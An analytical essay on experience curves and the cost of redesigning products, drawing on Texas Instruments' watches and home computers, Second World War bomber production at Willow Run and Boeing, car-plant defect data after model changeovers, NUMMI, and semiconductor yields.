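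**Digital watches.** In March 1976 Texas Instruments (TI) introduced a digital watch for $19.95. CNNMoney's *1976* credits the watch with helping to revive the company after the calculator price war. TI soon sold watches for under $10. In 1976 it called itself the leading supplier in a market it expected to grow from 3.5 million watches to 18 million.

Five years later TI had abandoned watches. Robinson gives the same explanation as for calculators. Semiconductor parts had fallen in cost so much faster than the rest of the watch that they no longer gave a company a decisive advantage, and TI concluded that success would depend on design and distribution. Time gave more weight to Japanese marketing. Liquid-crystal displays, which show the time continuously, also replaced the light-emitting displays of early watches, which the wearer lit by pressing a button. But TI made liquid-crystal watches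 too, so the new display probably didn't drive it out of the market. The size of its losses is unclear. Electronic Business' *Gunfight at high noon* (1983) puts them only at "millions".

TI launched the 99/4 home computer in 1979 at $1,150, about the price of an Apple II, while Atari's comparable machine cost $550, according to *The Home Computer War* (2026). TI's price included a monitor. According to *Creative Computing* (1984), the computer alone cost about $700 in 1980, and newer machines soon offered more for the money. TI released a revised version with a proper keyboard, the 99/4A, then cut the price to $200 by the summer of 1982 and below $100 in 1983.

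For a while, Henderson's strategy seemed to be working for TI. Electronic Business reported a market-research firm's estimates that TI's share rose from 13% of a $100 million market in 1981 to 24% of a $1.2 billion market in 1982. TI sold about 550,000 computers in 1982 and could not fill all its Christmas orders. It then planned to take as much as 40% of the 1983 market, which it forecast at 7 million machines. By July 1983, its warehouses held between 700,000 and a million unsold 99/4As.

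Making more computers could not solve TI's cost problem, because much of the cost came from the design. TI had used its own 16-bit processor, the TMS9900, which had so many connecting pins that the company had to develop special packaging for it. IEEE Spectrum's *The Texas Instruments 99/4* reports that engineers could not easily fit a later, cheaper TI chip into the existing computer. TI lost money on every machine. Pollack (1983) reported in *Retreat Set by Texas Instruments* that Commodore, with a cheaper design, could sell its VIC-20 at the same low price and make a profit. Commodore was also selling the more capable Commodore 64 for $200 or less.

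TI hoped to earn its profit on software and accessories instead, but it discouraged other companies from writing programs for the machine. In February 1983 an electrical fault forced TI to stop sales briefly. On October 28 it announced that it would leave the business. By Pollack's figures, TI's home computer business had lost $183 million in the second quarter and $330 million before taxes in the third, including a write-off. Those losses equal about $180 for each of the 2.8 million machines that TI eventually sold, at a time when buyers were paying $99 after a rebate.

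Rivals' prices ended TI's strategy in home computers, and TI's own forecast contributed. Demand was still growing quickly, but supply was growing faster. TI had not lost its production experience through a design change either. It would have done better to redesign the computer around a cheaper processor in 1981, because it had sold few machines by then and had little production experience to lose.

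### Aircraft, computers and picture tubes

Abernathy and Wayne's shorter cases fit their thesis better, because in them a changing product upset a company's plans. Douglas Aircraft expected a learning curve to lower the labour cost of its DC-9 airliner, but it was building several versions of the aircraft and hiring inexperienced workers in a tight labour market. Costs overran, and in 1967 the company merged with McDonnell. New workers also interrupt learning, so the case cannot show how much harm the design changes did.

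IBM took a larger risk with System/360, the family of compatible computers that it announced in 1964 to replace several older lines. Deliveries ran late, which Abernathy and Wayne treat as a result of changing so much at once. Even so, at the end of the decade, by Robinson's figures, IBM had 69% of the mainframe market, and RCA and General Electric, with 3.2% and 4%, decided that they could not afford to catch up. A market leader can evidently replace its own products and keep its position, even if the changeover is difficult.

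Television picture tubes have the clearest price record. The price fell 76%, from $34 to $8, as manufacturers gained experience. It rose to $51 when colour arrived, then fell 29% to $36.

The jump to $51, above the starting price, overstates how much experience was lost, because a colour tube was more complicated and would have cost more even if all the manufacturers' experience had still applied. If the figures average all the tubes sold, the changing mix of colour and monochrome also explains some of the rise. Manufacturers already knew how to form the glass, pump out the air and coat the screen, and that knowledge carried over, so the switch to colour only partly reset their experience. The size of the reset cannot be calculated from these prices, because nobody knows what a colour tube would have cost a company that had never made a monochrome one.

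BCG had found the same boundary in its own work. Henderson recalled a study of television components in which the costs of monochrome and colour parts fell at very different rates, although the same workers made both in the same factory with the same processes. He took this as a sign that each kind of part had its own place on a cost curve. If so, at least some of the experience gained on one product did not carry over to others made in the same factory.

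### Honda's answer to Yamaha

*Time—The Next Source of Competitive Advantage* (1988), by the BCG consultant George Stalk, describes how Honda used a strategy nearly opposite to TI's. In 1981 Yamaha announced a new factory that would make it the world's largest motorcycle manufacturer, ahead of Honda. Yamaha was seeking volume, as Henderson recommended. Honda responded partly by cutting prices but mostly by changing its products. Each company had about 60 models at the start. Over the next 18 months Honda introduced or replaced 113 models, while Yamaha made 37 changes. Yamaha's motorcycles began to look old, unsold stock filled its dealers' showrooms, and its president publicly conceded defeat.

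Stalk used a rule of thumb about factories to explain how a company could afford this. In a traditional plant, unit cost falls 15 to 25% when volume doubles and rises 20 to 35% when the number of product varieties doubles. At the middle of both ranges, a plant that doubles both volume and variety has about the same unit cost as before. A flexible factory, with quick tool changes and simple material flows, keeps the cost of variety lower. Stalk's volume effect comes mainly from scale rather than accumulated experience, but the flexible factory also reduces the changeover cost of replacing a model.

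Volume gave Yamaha little protection once buyers cared more about new models than about a slightly lower price. Honda may still have lost some production experience by changing its models, but many of the 113 probably shared engines, frames and other parts with earlier ones. If so, most of the work stayed the same and the setbacks were small. Honda was also the larger company, and it cut prices and advertised as well as introducing new models. Stalk was promoting speed as a strategy, much as Henderson had promoted volume.

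### BCG's later view

By 1984 confidence in the experience curve had fallen so far that Henderson defended it in *The Application and Misapplication of the Experience Curve*, blaming managers who had misunderstood and misapplied the idea. This defence is hard to test because he had written in 1973 that the absence of the effect was "almost a warning of mismanagement or misunderstanding," which means any failure would be blamed on the company rather than the curve.

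BCG conceded more in 2013, when it reviewed the theory for its fiftieth anniversary. It still thought the curve had been a sound guide to pricing and investment through the 1970s, when new products were relatively infrequent, but it now considered the curve insufficient for many industries. It divided experience into two kinds. Experience in fulfilling demand means making an existing product more cheaply through repetition and small improvements. Experience in shaping demand means creating new products by guessing what buyers want, testing the guess and trying again. On BCG's chart, a company moves down one cost curve and then jumps to the next. It gets better at jumping with practice, and part of the skill is forgetting lessons that no longer apply.

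This differs from Henderson's position, because a company that is behind on one product can overtake the leader by starting first on the next. TI did so in calculators. But the evidence in BCG's article is thin, because none of its main examples of new-product skill had to relearn how to manufacture something. ARM designs processors and leaves their manufacture to partners, and Facebook and Netflix are internet companies.

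The manufacturing examples also combine the effects of production experience and design changes. BCG cites hard-disk drives as an example of making existing products more cheaply, with cost falling about 50% per doubling of cumulative production and the price of a gigabyte dropping from $80,000 in 1984 to $6 in 2001. But manufacturers redesigned their drives many times over those years to store more data, and much of the fall came from these redesigns.

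BCG lists four ways for a company to balance the two kinds of experience. Two of them, separating the activities and switching between them, resemble Abernathy and Wayne's remedies of separate plants and periodic redesign. BCG suggests measuring skill at new products by how often a company launches them or by their share of sales. Before deciding whether to move to a new product, a manufacturer also needs to know how much of its production experience will still apply, and neither figure measures that.

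## American bombers in the Second World War

American aircraft factories recorded the labour hours that went into each month's aircraft and the design changes made during production, which few consumer-goods companies published. Between July 1940 and August 1945 they built almost 300,000 military aircraft. Their main customer, the Army Air Forces (AAF), kept asking for alterations because combat exposed faults that nobody had foreseen. Ford could keep selling an outdated Model T for years, but an air force that froze a bomber's design would be sending crews out in aircraft whose weaknesses the enemy already knew. Yet every alteration threatened to slow production when the AAF badly needed more aircraft.

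### The case for freezing the designs

Before the war, an order for fifty aircraft counted as large. Skilled mechanics assembled each aircraft and adjusted the parts until they fitted. When the government began ordering aircraft by the thousand in 1940, manufacturers asked it to freeze its designs so they could standardise parts and produce at a steady rate, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history.

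The Army considered expanding its air fleet around a few proven models, but its aircraft had to fight in too many conditions. Some needed protection against desert sand and others against arctic cold. Crews wanted more guns, armour and fuel, and target-finding equipment was changing especially fast. The Army Air Forces kept the same basic models and looked for ways to modify them without stopping production.

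### Ford's Willow Run plant

At Willow Run, a government-owned plant in Michigan, Ford set out to use the methods of the car industry to build the B-24, a heavy bomber designed by another company, Consolidated. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* (1999) describes a 67-acre building with moving conveyors, permanent steel dies and heavy fixtures meant to last. Ford divided the aircraft into about 70 subassemblies and joined them progressively along a line. As with the Model T, much of the knowledge of how to make the product was built into the tools, so changing the product meant changing the tools.

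Ford started production later than most other airframe makers and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had first asked for. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history site, reports that the AAF used Ford's first version, the B-24E, mainly for training because its guns and other equipment were out of date. Willow Run built most of the next version, the B-24H. The B-24H had a powered gun turret in the nose because the B-24 had proved vulnerable to attack from the front. It also had about 50 other changes to the airframe.

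Sources differ on how much the design changes explain the slow start. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* describes the changes as particularly troubling because Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, and each modification meant slow, expensive work on the assembly line. Ford gave them as one reason for the delay. The official history puts more weight on the difficulty of adapting car-making methods to airframes.

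Consolidated's own plant in San Diego was also revising the B-24 during production, yet it cut the labour in each aircraft by 42%, from 24,800 hours in January 1943 to 14,500 a year later. Consolidated had started earlier and knew the aircraft, so this is only a partial check on Ford's experience. It suggests that frequent changes alone need not keep a factory from improving, and that Ford's rigid tooling made them harder to absorb. Ford's records for 1943 include a "List of Block Changes and Hours Required", according to The Henry Ford's *Bibliography*, and those hours would show more directly how much the changes hurt production.

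Willow Run eventually succeeded. The official history calls it "the prime example of mass production of aircraft" in 1944 and 1945, and Mishina thinks it was highly efficient once it was running. But the war ended before the plant reached its peak capacity.

### Production blocks and modification centres

Early in the war, some factories tried to make each change on the line as soon as the request arrived. The result was confusion about what equipment any particular aircraft carried, as Warbirds and Airshows' *WWII Aircraft Manufacturing* describes. The AAF and its suppliers settled on a compromise:

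1. Factory engineers collected change orders and held back those that could wait.
2. They introduced a whole group of changes together at the start of a production block, a numbered batch of aircraft that the factory then built to one fixed design.
3. If a change could not wait for the next block, the factory still delivered the aircraft in its standard form. Crews flew it to a modification centre, a separate workshop that fitted the new equipment.
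4. Once the factory had included the change in a later block, the modification centre dropped that job and took on newer ones.

A block usually contained 100 to 200 aircraft, though some were smaller, according to Vintage Aviation News' *Setting the Record Straight*. Boeing made 1,549 engineering changes over the 6,847 B-17 bombers of the main production versions, or about one for every four or five aircraft. At that rate, a block of 100 would have started with about 23 changes on average, and a block of 200 with about 45.

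Like Chevrolet's two-step engine change, grouping design changes into blocks does little to reduce relearning but makes the changeover easier. Planners can prepare the tools, drawings and parts for all the changes in advance, and the line then runs undisturbed until the next block. At Boeing's peak rate of 362 aircraft a month, a week's stoppage would have reduced output by more than 80 bombers.

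The idea for the modification centres came from General George Brett's visit to Britain in 1941, when he found the British altering many of the American aircraft they received. The first centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. The AAF had expected manufacturers to run the centres, but the manufacturers were too busy, so it turned to the airlines, which already had maintenance shops. There were twelve centres by July 1942 and twenty-eight during the war, though never all at once.

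The government spent $100 million on buildings and equipment for twenty-one of the modification centres, about 0.2% of the $45 billion cost of the whole aircraft programme. That figure excludes wages. At their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people, equal to about 3.5% of the 1.3 million who worked for the main aircraft, engine and propeller contractors at the end of 1943. The AAF's own depots also did a great deal of modification. In Europe alone, two bases with about 28,000 men used most of their resources for it in 1944.

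Modifying one aircraft took from a dozen to many hundreds of hours, and heavy bombers needed the most. Boeing took about 18,600 hours to build a B-17 in January 1944, so even 900 hours of modification would have added only about 5%. Factory learning curves normally omit these hours, which makes wartime production look slightly cheaper than it was.

Some of the effort was wasted, since workers at the centres sometimes had to remove equipment that the factory had just installed. The variety of models also complicated repairs. The Pratt & Whitney R-1830 engine, which powered the B-24, went through 24 models, and none was completely interchangeable with another, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Frequent model changes made it hard to predict which spare parts the AAF would need, and it had shortages of some and surpluses of others even late in the war.

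The official history concludes that the AAF could not have cut the modification work substantially before 1944 without unacceptable delays in production. It does not estimate how many aircraft the system saved, but the AAF's later behaviour fits its conclusion. In the summer of 1944, when the AAF was confident of getting enough aircraft, it began moving more of the modifications back onto the assembly lines and accepted the risk of delay. Separate workshops were worth their cost mainly while each extra bomber was urgently needed.

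### Boeing's B-17

Boeing made its largest design change to the B-17 before it had much production experience to lose. By 1940 it had ordered materials and planned production for only small batches. It then enlarged the rear fuselage for the B-17E to fit more gunners and guns, which made about 75% of its tools obsolete. But Boeing had built only 134 of the earlier versions when B-17E production began, and it kept the basic design for the 6,847 aircraft that followed. Under the setback formula, a reset at that point costs little.

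The smaller changes continued throughout production. Mishina counts 155 for the B-17E, 760 for the B-17F and 634 for the B-17G. Few made the aircraft easier to build. Most were made in response to requests from the battlefield, and the added guns and equipment made assembly more complex.

Labour hours still fell steeply. The five aircraft that Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours each. By August 1944 the average had fallen 89%, to 15,316. A standard learning curve fitted to the monthly figures has a slope of about 72%, steeper than the 80% usual for airframes.

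Changes on this scale evidently did not wipe out what Boeing had learned. They may still have slowed the fall in hours, since nobody knows how quickly hours would have fallen if the B-17 had stayed the same. Monthly averages can also hide a brief rise in hours at the start of a block.

### What Mishina credits instead of repetition

Mishina finds that few of the usual explanations for falling labour hours fit Plant No. 2 after the first year. Boeing had made 96% of its wartime investment in the plant by the end of 1942. The workers were not becoming more skilled, because many experienced men had enlisted or moved into supervision. The number of women employed rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944. At peak efficiency, most of the workforce had worked in a factory for only a year or two.

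The plant nevertheless produced 362 aircraft in March 1944, using space and tools that Boeing had planned for 75 a month. This was possible because the average time an aircraft spent in the building fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944.

Mishina attributes much of the saving to two improvements. One was that parts fitted better. Assembly took about 80% of direct labour, and workers spent a substantial part of that time reworking parts that did not fit. Boeing's tooling superintendent described a worker who switched to a hand tool when his machine broke down. The worker kept to the schedule, but his parts caused problems later in production. Boeing reduced such errors with templates, illustrated instructions and stricter procedures.

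Boeing also improved the flow of work by dividing the aircraft into smaller and smaller subassemblies, so that more people could work on it at once without getting in each other's way. An overhead crane could move a fuselage section only when the next station had an empty fixture to hold it, so any delay soon held up the sections behind it. The office staff for production planning and control, who kept everything on time, grew from 200 people in 1939 to 2,960 in 1945, although the later figure includes staff for the newer B-29 bomber.

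If most of the learning was in scheduling, procedures and the supply of accurate parts, most of it would still apply after a gun mounting changed. The workers who fitted the gun would have to relearn some of their work, but the planners could coordinate the new parts much as they had the old ones. This would explain how Boeing kept improving through more than 1,500 changes. It is also consistent with Jefferson's estimate that operators' own learning accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement in airframe costs.

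Mishina goes further and argues that repetition alone did not make the plant more efficient. He compares cumulative output with another measure of experience, the plant's highest monthly output to date. The two measures diverged after March 1944, when Boeing cut production. Cumulative output kept growing, but the hours per aircraft stopped falling and then rose to 21,357 by December. When Mishina includes both measures in one regression, cumulative output has no significant effect. He concludes that the plant became more efficient when it had to reach a higher rate of output, because managers then had to solve new problems.

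The argument depends on a few months at a single plant. Boeing began converting that plant, Plant No. 2, to the B-29 in April 1944, which could have raised the hours spent on each B-17 for reasons unrelated to learning. Mishina acknowledges this possibility but thinks the smaller scale of production explains the rise. Ross Thomson, an economist who commented on the study, accepts most of its account of the period after mid-1942 but attributes much of the earlier, faster improvement to new equipment and mass-production methods.

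Boeing's approach also differed from Ford's. Mishina describes Boeing's Plant No. 2 as close to an empty box with cranes, and Boeing could rearrange it or change its rate of output without rebuilding a line. He cites Jonathan Zeitlin's *Flexibility and Mass Production at War* (1995), which compares aircraft manufacture in Britain, the United States and Germany, for the view that a factory's initial design largely determines whether it gains from scale or from learning. British manufacturers made a choice closer to Boeing's. According to a history published by the RAF, the industry improved its methods and hired many unskilled workers but stayed highly flexible.

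### Experience and the passage of time

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020), a broader study, reaches a different conclusion from Mishina's about repetition. It uses wartime data because the effect of experience on cost is hard to isolate in peacetime. Low prices increase peacetime sales, so falling costs may be a cause of rising output as well as a result of it. Peacetime output also tends to grow steadily, which makes the effect of experience hard to separate from general progress over time. During the war, orders depended mainly on military need, and output rose and then fell.

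They assembled three data sets and estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with each product's cumulative output and how much with a steady trend over time.

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours: 152 series, mostly aircraft | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs: 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices: branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

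Experience therefore lowered costs, but a third or more of the fall was associated with the passage of time. This trend might reflect better machine tools, improvements in management or knowledge from other industries. A company that changes its design keeps any savings from these sources. For labour hours, the change would put at risk at most the two-thirds of the reduction that came from making the particular product.

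Monthly output made almost no difference once Lafond and colleagues had allowed for experience and time. At Ford, for instance, production of the M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the hours per vehicle kept falling. They conclude that Mishina's result does not hold for their data as a whole. Their study covers far more products, so it is the better guide to wartime industry in general. The move to the B-29 may explain why Plant No. 2 differed.

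The study by Lafond and colleagues does not record design changes, so it cannot show how much learning is lost when a design changes. It treats most wartime goods as fixed designs, partly because modification centres made so many of the alterations. The researchers warn that this limits how far their results apply to products that companies redesign repeatedly.

### Later aircraft with known design changes

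In his 1936 paper on airframe costs, T. P. Wright assumed that "no major changes will be introduced during construction." In *The Impact of Learning Curve Model Selection and Criteria for Cost Estimation* (2016), Honious, Johnson and colleagues at the Air Force Institute of Technology tested what happens when that assumption fails. They looked for military aircraft that had changed configuration during steady production on a single line. They found four programmes and could analyse three, which they left unnamed because the data were confidential.

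The researchers divided each programme's labour hours at the points where the design changed and fitted a separate learning curve to each part. They then extended the curve from before a change to forecast the new version's hours, and compared this forecast with the actual hours. Honious and Johnson give seven such comparisons in the slides for the study. The new version took more hours than forecast in six of them. The differences ranged from 3% fewer hours to 36% more, with a median of 8% more.

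The researchers also report that labour hours almost always differed significantly before and after a change. This is less informative than it appears, because hours fall with ordinary learning and would have differed even if the design had stayed the same. The comparison with a forecast is a better test because it allows for the learning already under way.

In one programme, the factory recovered quickly from a design change at aircraft 72. Its learning curve had a slope of 63% before the change and 50% over the 53 aircraft after it, meaning that hours fell faster than before. The old slope returned after 19 aircraft, and total hours for the new version were only 0.3% above the forecast. This looks like a scallop, with a jump in hours and then a rapid decline. It also counts against the convention that a factory stays a fixed number of units behind after a change. Under that convention,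 the slope over the last 34 aircraft would still have been about 52%, but the measured slope was about 64%.

The evidence for so precise a pattern is thin. The slopes come from less than one doubling of output, and the researchers examined the recovery in only this programme. The institute's repository also lists Honious's thesis, *An Analysis of the Impact of Configuration Changes to the Learning Curve*, as withdrawn and gives no reason. The seven comparisons do not separate relearning from any work that the new version added, so part of even the 36% overrun may be the labour of building a more complicated aircraft.

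## Model changeovers in modern car plants

Monthly averages of labour hours can hide a brief setback after a design change. A plant's log of the errors on every car is more detailed. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses such a log from an assembly plant of an unnamed major carmaker. The log covers about 190,000 cars over a production year that began in August, and it includes the time and outcome of several hundred operations on each car.

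The plant was starting almost from scratch. Its midsize car had just had its first major redesign in six model years. The company had also rearranged the assembly line, bought new equipment and introduced team production, in which workers share a set of related tasks and rotate through them. The equipment then stayed the same all year, so the improvement that followed did not come from further equipment changes.

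Levitt and colleagues measured defects instead of labour hours, because the company often changed the speed of the line to suit demand or holidays. They counted any operation that went wrong during assembly as a defect, whether or not someone fixed it before the car left the plant, so defects are only a partial guide to cost.

### The first year after the redesign

The first cars had about 70 defects each. Eight weeks later the average was about 20, and by the end of the year it was about 10. The study's introduction gives the eight-week fall as more than 80%, but a drop from 70 to 20 is closer to 70%. Each doubling of cumulative output reduced defects by about 19%. Cumulative output grew a hundredfold in the first eight weeks, which at that rate should cut defects by 75%.

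The plant's quality audits make it unlikely that workers had simply stopped reporting problems. Inspectors examined 15 to 20 finished cars a day and scored their faults by severity. The scores fell by about 70% in the first eight to ten weeks, and the most serious faults declined fastest.

The changeover temporarily raised defect rates well above their level at the end of the previous model year, when the plant had been making the old design for more than six years. The study cannot separate the effect of the new car from that of the new way of building it, because the company introduced both at once.

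Levitt and colleagues also tested whether quality improved with output or just with time. When they added a time trend to the calculation, the effect of output remained, and defects rose very slightly each week. In the wartime data of Lafond and colleagues, by contrast, a third or more of the fall in cost was associated with the passage of time. The difference may arise because a single plant with fixed equipment has little chance in one year to benefit from better machines or from advances elsewhere in the industry.

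The slight rise over time could mean that the plant was losing what it had learned. Levitt and colleagues estimate that it lost 3 to 7% of its accumulated experience each week. At those rates, a factory that stood idle for five months, as Ford's did in 1927, would lose between half and four-fifths of its experience even if the product never changed. On this plant's learning curve, that would raise defects by roughly 25 to 75%. But the evidence for this loss is weak, because a model that includes it fits the data hardly better than one with a plain time trend.

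### New workers and new models

Two events during the year separate the effect of new workers from the effect of a new product. Seven weeks after production began, the company added a second shift of workers who had never built the car and had spent one week watching the first shift. From the start, they made slightly fewer defects than the first shift was making at the time, and over the year their defect rate was about 5 to 10% lower. They were probably also less experienced than the first shift, because senior workers had first choice of hours and most preferred the day shift, according to an account of the study by Chicago Booth, the business school where Syverson teaches.

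The new shift did so well because the plant had already built the lessons of the first seven weeks into the work. Each team looked after about five consecutive operations and listed its problems on a whiteboard. Managers visited about every two weeks and decided with the team what to fix. A fix might involve moving the tools at a station or regrouping the operations, and the next person to work there would benefit without having to learn anything. Absences had little effect for the same reason. Levitt and colleagues calculate that holding absenteeism at the level of the plant's better weeks would have reduced defects by only about 1%.

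The whiteboard fixes were small, deliberate changes to the process, and factories learn partly through such changes. In their study of an electronics company, Adler and Clark separated first-order learning, which comes from repetition, from second-order learning, which comes from management decisions such as engineering changes and training. They describe the relationship between the two as complex. An engineering change can remove a recurring problem but also disrupt people who had learned to work around it, so counting a factory's engineering changes does not show whether they helped.

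New models had a very different effect from new workers. The plant began with one version of the car, Model 1, and added Model 2 after 17 weeks and Model 3 after another 13. All three had similar body frames and powertrains, but each needed some of its own parts and assembly steps. Models 1 and 2 were sedans sold under different makes, and Model 3 was a specialised version of Model 1.

Model 1 started with about 70 defects a car. By the time Model 2 entered production, that number had fallen by 85%, to about 10 or 11. Model 2 started well above that level but below 70, and it caught up with Model 1 within four weeks. Model 3 also started high and improved quickly, but it never caught up. Over the last 12 weeks of the year, it averaged about 16 defects a car, compared with about 8 for each of the others.

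This complicates the explanation for Boeing's steady progress on the B-17. A factory whose knowledge is in its tools and procedures instead of its workers can replace its workforce cheaply, but that knowledge may not suit a new product. A tool rack arranged for Model 1's door trim helps anyone who fits that trim but may be useless for Model 2's. Boeing's experience probably carried over partly because each change to the B-17 was small compared with the whole aircraft.

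### How much experience carried over

The learning rates in the study allow a rough estimate of each new model's initial defect rate. If the plant had built about 40,000 of Model 2 and 10,000 of Model 3 by the last 12 weeks, working back along each model's curve from its late-year defect rate gives about 25 defects per car for Model 2 and 43 for Model 3 after the first hundred cars of each. Halving or doubling the assumed output changes these figures by about 15%. For Model 1, with an assumed output of 100,000 cars, the same method gives 79 defects per car, somewhat above the actual starting rate of about 70.

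| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in defects per doubling of the model's own output | 20–22% | 12–13% | 14–15% |
| Defects per car near the start | about 70 | about 25 (estimate) | about 43 (estimate) |
| Defects per car in the last 12 weeks | about 8 | about 8 | about 16 |
| Share of Model 1's improvement already present at the start | – | about 75% | about 45% |
| Equivalent setback on Model 1's curve | – | about 93% | about 99% |

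The last two rows use the two measures of lost learning from Johnstone's aircraft example. Model 2 began with about three-quarters of the improvement that the plant had made on Model 1. Measured as a setback, it began as if the plant had built only about 2,200 cars instead of 31,000, so it retained about 7% of the plant's experience. The plant lost the experience that had taken longest to accumulate and had brought the least improvement per car.

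A model that benefits from experience with earlier models starts production with many of the easy problems already solved, so it has less room to improve as its own output doubles. The smaller improvement per doubling on Models 2 and 3 therefore does not mean that the plant had become worse at learning.

Model 2 also recovered faster than expected under the usual convention for estimating setbacks, which is to treat the plant as a fixed number of cars behind. On that basis, Model 2 would still have had at least a third more defects than Model 1 after four weeks, but the two rates had met by then. The plant apparently relearned a half-familiar job faster than it had learned the original one, as in Cochran's formula. Model 3's record looks more like a permanent loss, but a specialised car may simply be harder to build and so have more defects however long production continues.

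Judging by warranty claims, the lost quality cost little. Levitt and colleagues matched each car's defects to claims made within about a year of production and found that each additional defect was associated with about 48 cents more in warranty payments. At that rate, the fall of 60 defects over the year was worth about $29 a car, and starting Model 2 at 25 defects instead of 10 cost about $7 on each of the first cars. These figures leave out later claims, the labour of fixing faults inside the plant and any harm to the company's reputation, so the true cost was higher.

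### The effect on cars already in production

The setback formula counts only a design change's cost to the changed product. At this plant, new models also increased defects in existing ones. Defects on Model 1 rose by nearly 10% during the five weeks of Model 2's build-up and by almost 30% during the three weeks of Model 3's. The arrival of the second shift also raised first-shift defects by about 15% for three weeks.

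Levitt and colleagues suggest that Model 3 harmed Model 1, its closest relative, because solving Model 3's early problems drew more resources away from Model 1 than from Model 2. Errors spreading along the line may also have contributed, since a worker who stops to correct a fault has less time for the next car. Levitt and colleagues found that each defect led to about a tenth of a defect on the car behind it, with a detectable effect on at least 15 cars. Such spreading is unlikely to be the main cause, because it should have raised Model 2's defects as well, and they did not rise.

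If problem solvers' time was the scarce resource, it limits how many changes a plant can introduce at once. A 30% rise in defects for a few weeks matters little when defects are already low and the next new model is months away. If several new models arrived together, the plant would have fewer people to work on each one, and problems on all of them would last longer.

The effect of a change may also depend on which part of the line it touches. Early in the year, the worst fifth of the assembly stations produced about 90% of all defects, and just over half of those stations were still in the worst fifth at the end. The worst stations tended to be the same on both shifts. A new model that requires a small change at one of these stations might be harder to introduce than one that requires many changes elsewhere.

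### Preparing for a changeover at NUMMI

A company can prepare for the problems of a new model before it reaches the production line. Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1999), in *Flexibility Versus Efficiency*, followed two model changeovers at NUMMI, the California plant that Toyota and General Motors ran as a joint venture. They started from an argument in organisation theory, close to Abernathy and Wayne's, that a company has to choose between efficiency and flexibility. According to this argument, efficiency needs bureaucracy (standard procedures and narrowly defined jobs), which makes an organisation slow to change. Other researchers had replied that a well-organised company can have more of both, and the NUMMI study examines the obstacles to this and how a plant might overcome them.

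NUMMI had standard procedures for planning and carrying out changeovers as well as for production, so its staff did not have to invent a process for each new model. It moved some production workers off the line to review the new design and plan the jobs, built pilot cars before regular production, and passed on lessons from one changeover to the next.

These practices reduce different costs. Workers who review a design can spot a part that is awkward to fit before anyone has paid for the tools, which saves changeover costs as well as relearning. Building pilot cars gets the plant through the steepest part of the learning curve while it is making few cars. On the curve that Levitt and colleagues measured, defects fall by 75% between the first car and the hundredth, and by 75% again over the next 9,900. Their plant built a few dozen prototypes a week before regular production began, with extremely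 high defect rates. The study excludes these cars, so the figure of 70 defects already reflects some practice.

Recording lessons for the next changeover builds experience in changing models, which is different from experience in building a particular one. Knowing how to plan a pilot build remains useful after a new dashboard makes the details of fitting the old one useless. A plant that changes models regularly gets better at it, much as BCG later argued that companies improve at moving from one product to the next.

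NUMMI is a single plant that adopted these practices together with the rest of Toyota's production system, so how much each practice contributed, and whether another company could copy one without the others, cannot be determined from this case. The practices also take workers away from building this year's car to review next year's design, and pilot cars take up parts, space and engineers' time.

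### The reply to Abernathy and Wayne

Abernathy and Wayne expected the steps that lower the cost of a standard product to reduce a company's ability to change it. The evidence from car plants supports a weaker version of this claim. Part of the loss depends on how a company organises the work, and managers can reduce that part by preparing for the change and by turning what workers learn into better procedures. Learning rates also vary widely between companies in the same industry, and even between parts of one company, which suggests that they depend on more than the product and the number of units made.

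But the new models at Levitt and colleagues' plant still started with far more defects than the old one, although they shared a platform and the same teams built them. The plant had also spent heavily on equipment before the year began. The study does not measure this changeover cost, which remains even if quality recovers quickly.

This plant also changed its designs rarely. It had left the basic car alone for six model years and then made all the major changes together, which is close to Abernathy and Wayne's remedy of periodic redesign. The plant's learning curve can be used to estimate the effect of redesigning more often. If every redesign returned defects to about 70 a car and the plant always built 190,000 cars a year, the average car would have about 6 defects with a redesign every six years, about 10 with one every year, and about 22 with one every month.

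A monthly redesign would probably be a smaller change than this one and so reduce quality less each time. But the plant would have only weeks to prepare, and its engineers would still be solving the last model's problems when the next one arrived. The changeovers in both studies were planned well in advance and replaced one car with another of the same general kind, so they are poor evidence about changes that come without warning or about a switch to a product that needs different machines and suppliers.

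## Memory chips and AI processors

Chip companies redesign their products more often than the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied. Makers of memory chips replace their main product every three to five years, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, now does so about once a year. The cost of storing a bit or performing a calculation has fallen enormously, even though such frequent redesign ought to keep costs high, mainly because each new generation of chips does several times as much as the one before.

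### Yield

A factory makes many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then tests each one. The yield is the share that work. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips turn out to be good, so

cost per working chip = cost of the wafer space for one chip ÷ yield

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that up to 90% of a new memory chip's output may be defective at first, and that this share can later fall below 10%. Raising the share of chips that work from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip by 89%.

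Yield starts low because a chip goes through a long series of steps, and a fault at any of them can ruin it. If a process has 300 steps and each leaves 99.5% of the chips intact, only 22% survive them all. Cutting the failure rate of each step from 0.5% to 0.05% raises the yield to 86%. Many causes of failure are hard to foresee. In its technology journal, Intel (1998) mentions air pressure, rinse water temperature and, in one case with catastrophic results, the length of a cooling hose. Engineers find such causes by running wafers and studying the failures, and a process with smaller features brings new causes.

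Yield cannot exceed 100%, so the savings from improving it eventually run out, whereas under a power law cost keeps falling as production grows. A factory that has reached a 90% yield can lower its cost by only another 10% by raising it further. Intel's figures for typical yields at the three main stages of manufacture imply an overall yield of about 14% in 1975 and 76% in 1997, a fivefold gain. Over a similar period, the cost of each circuit element on a chip fell by several orders of magnitude, while the cost of a whole chip stayed roughly constant. Most of the saving came from fitting more elements onto each chip. Features shrank from 2 microns to 0.25, which allows 64 times as many elements in the same area.

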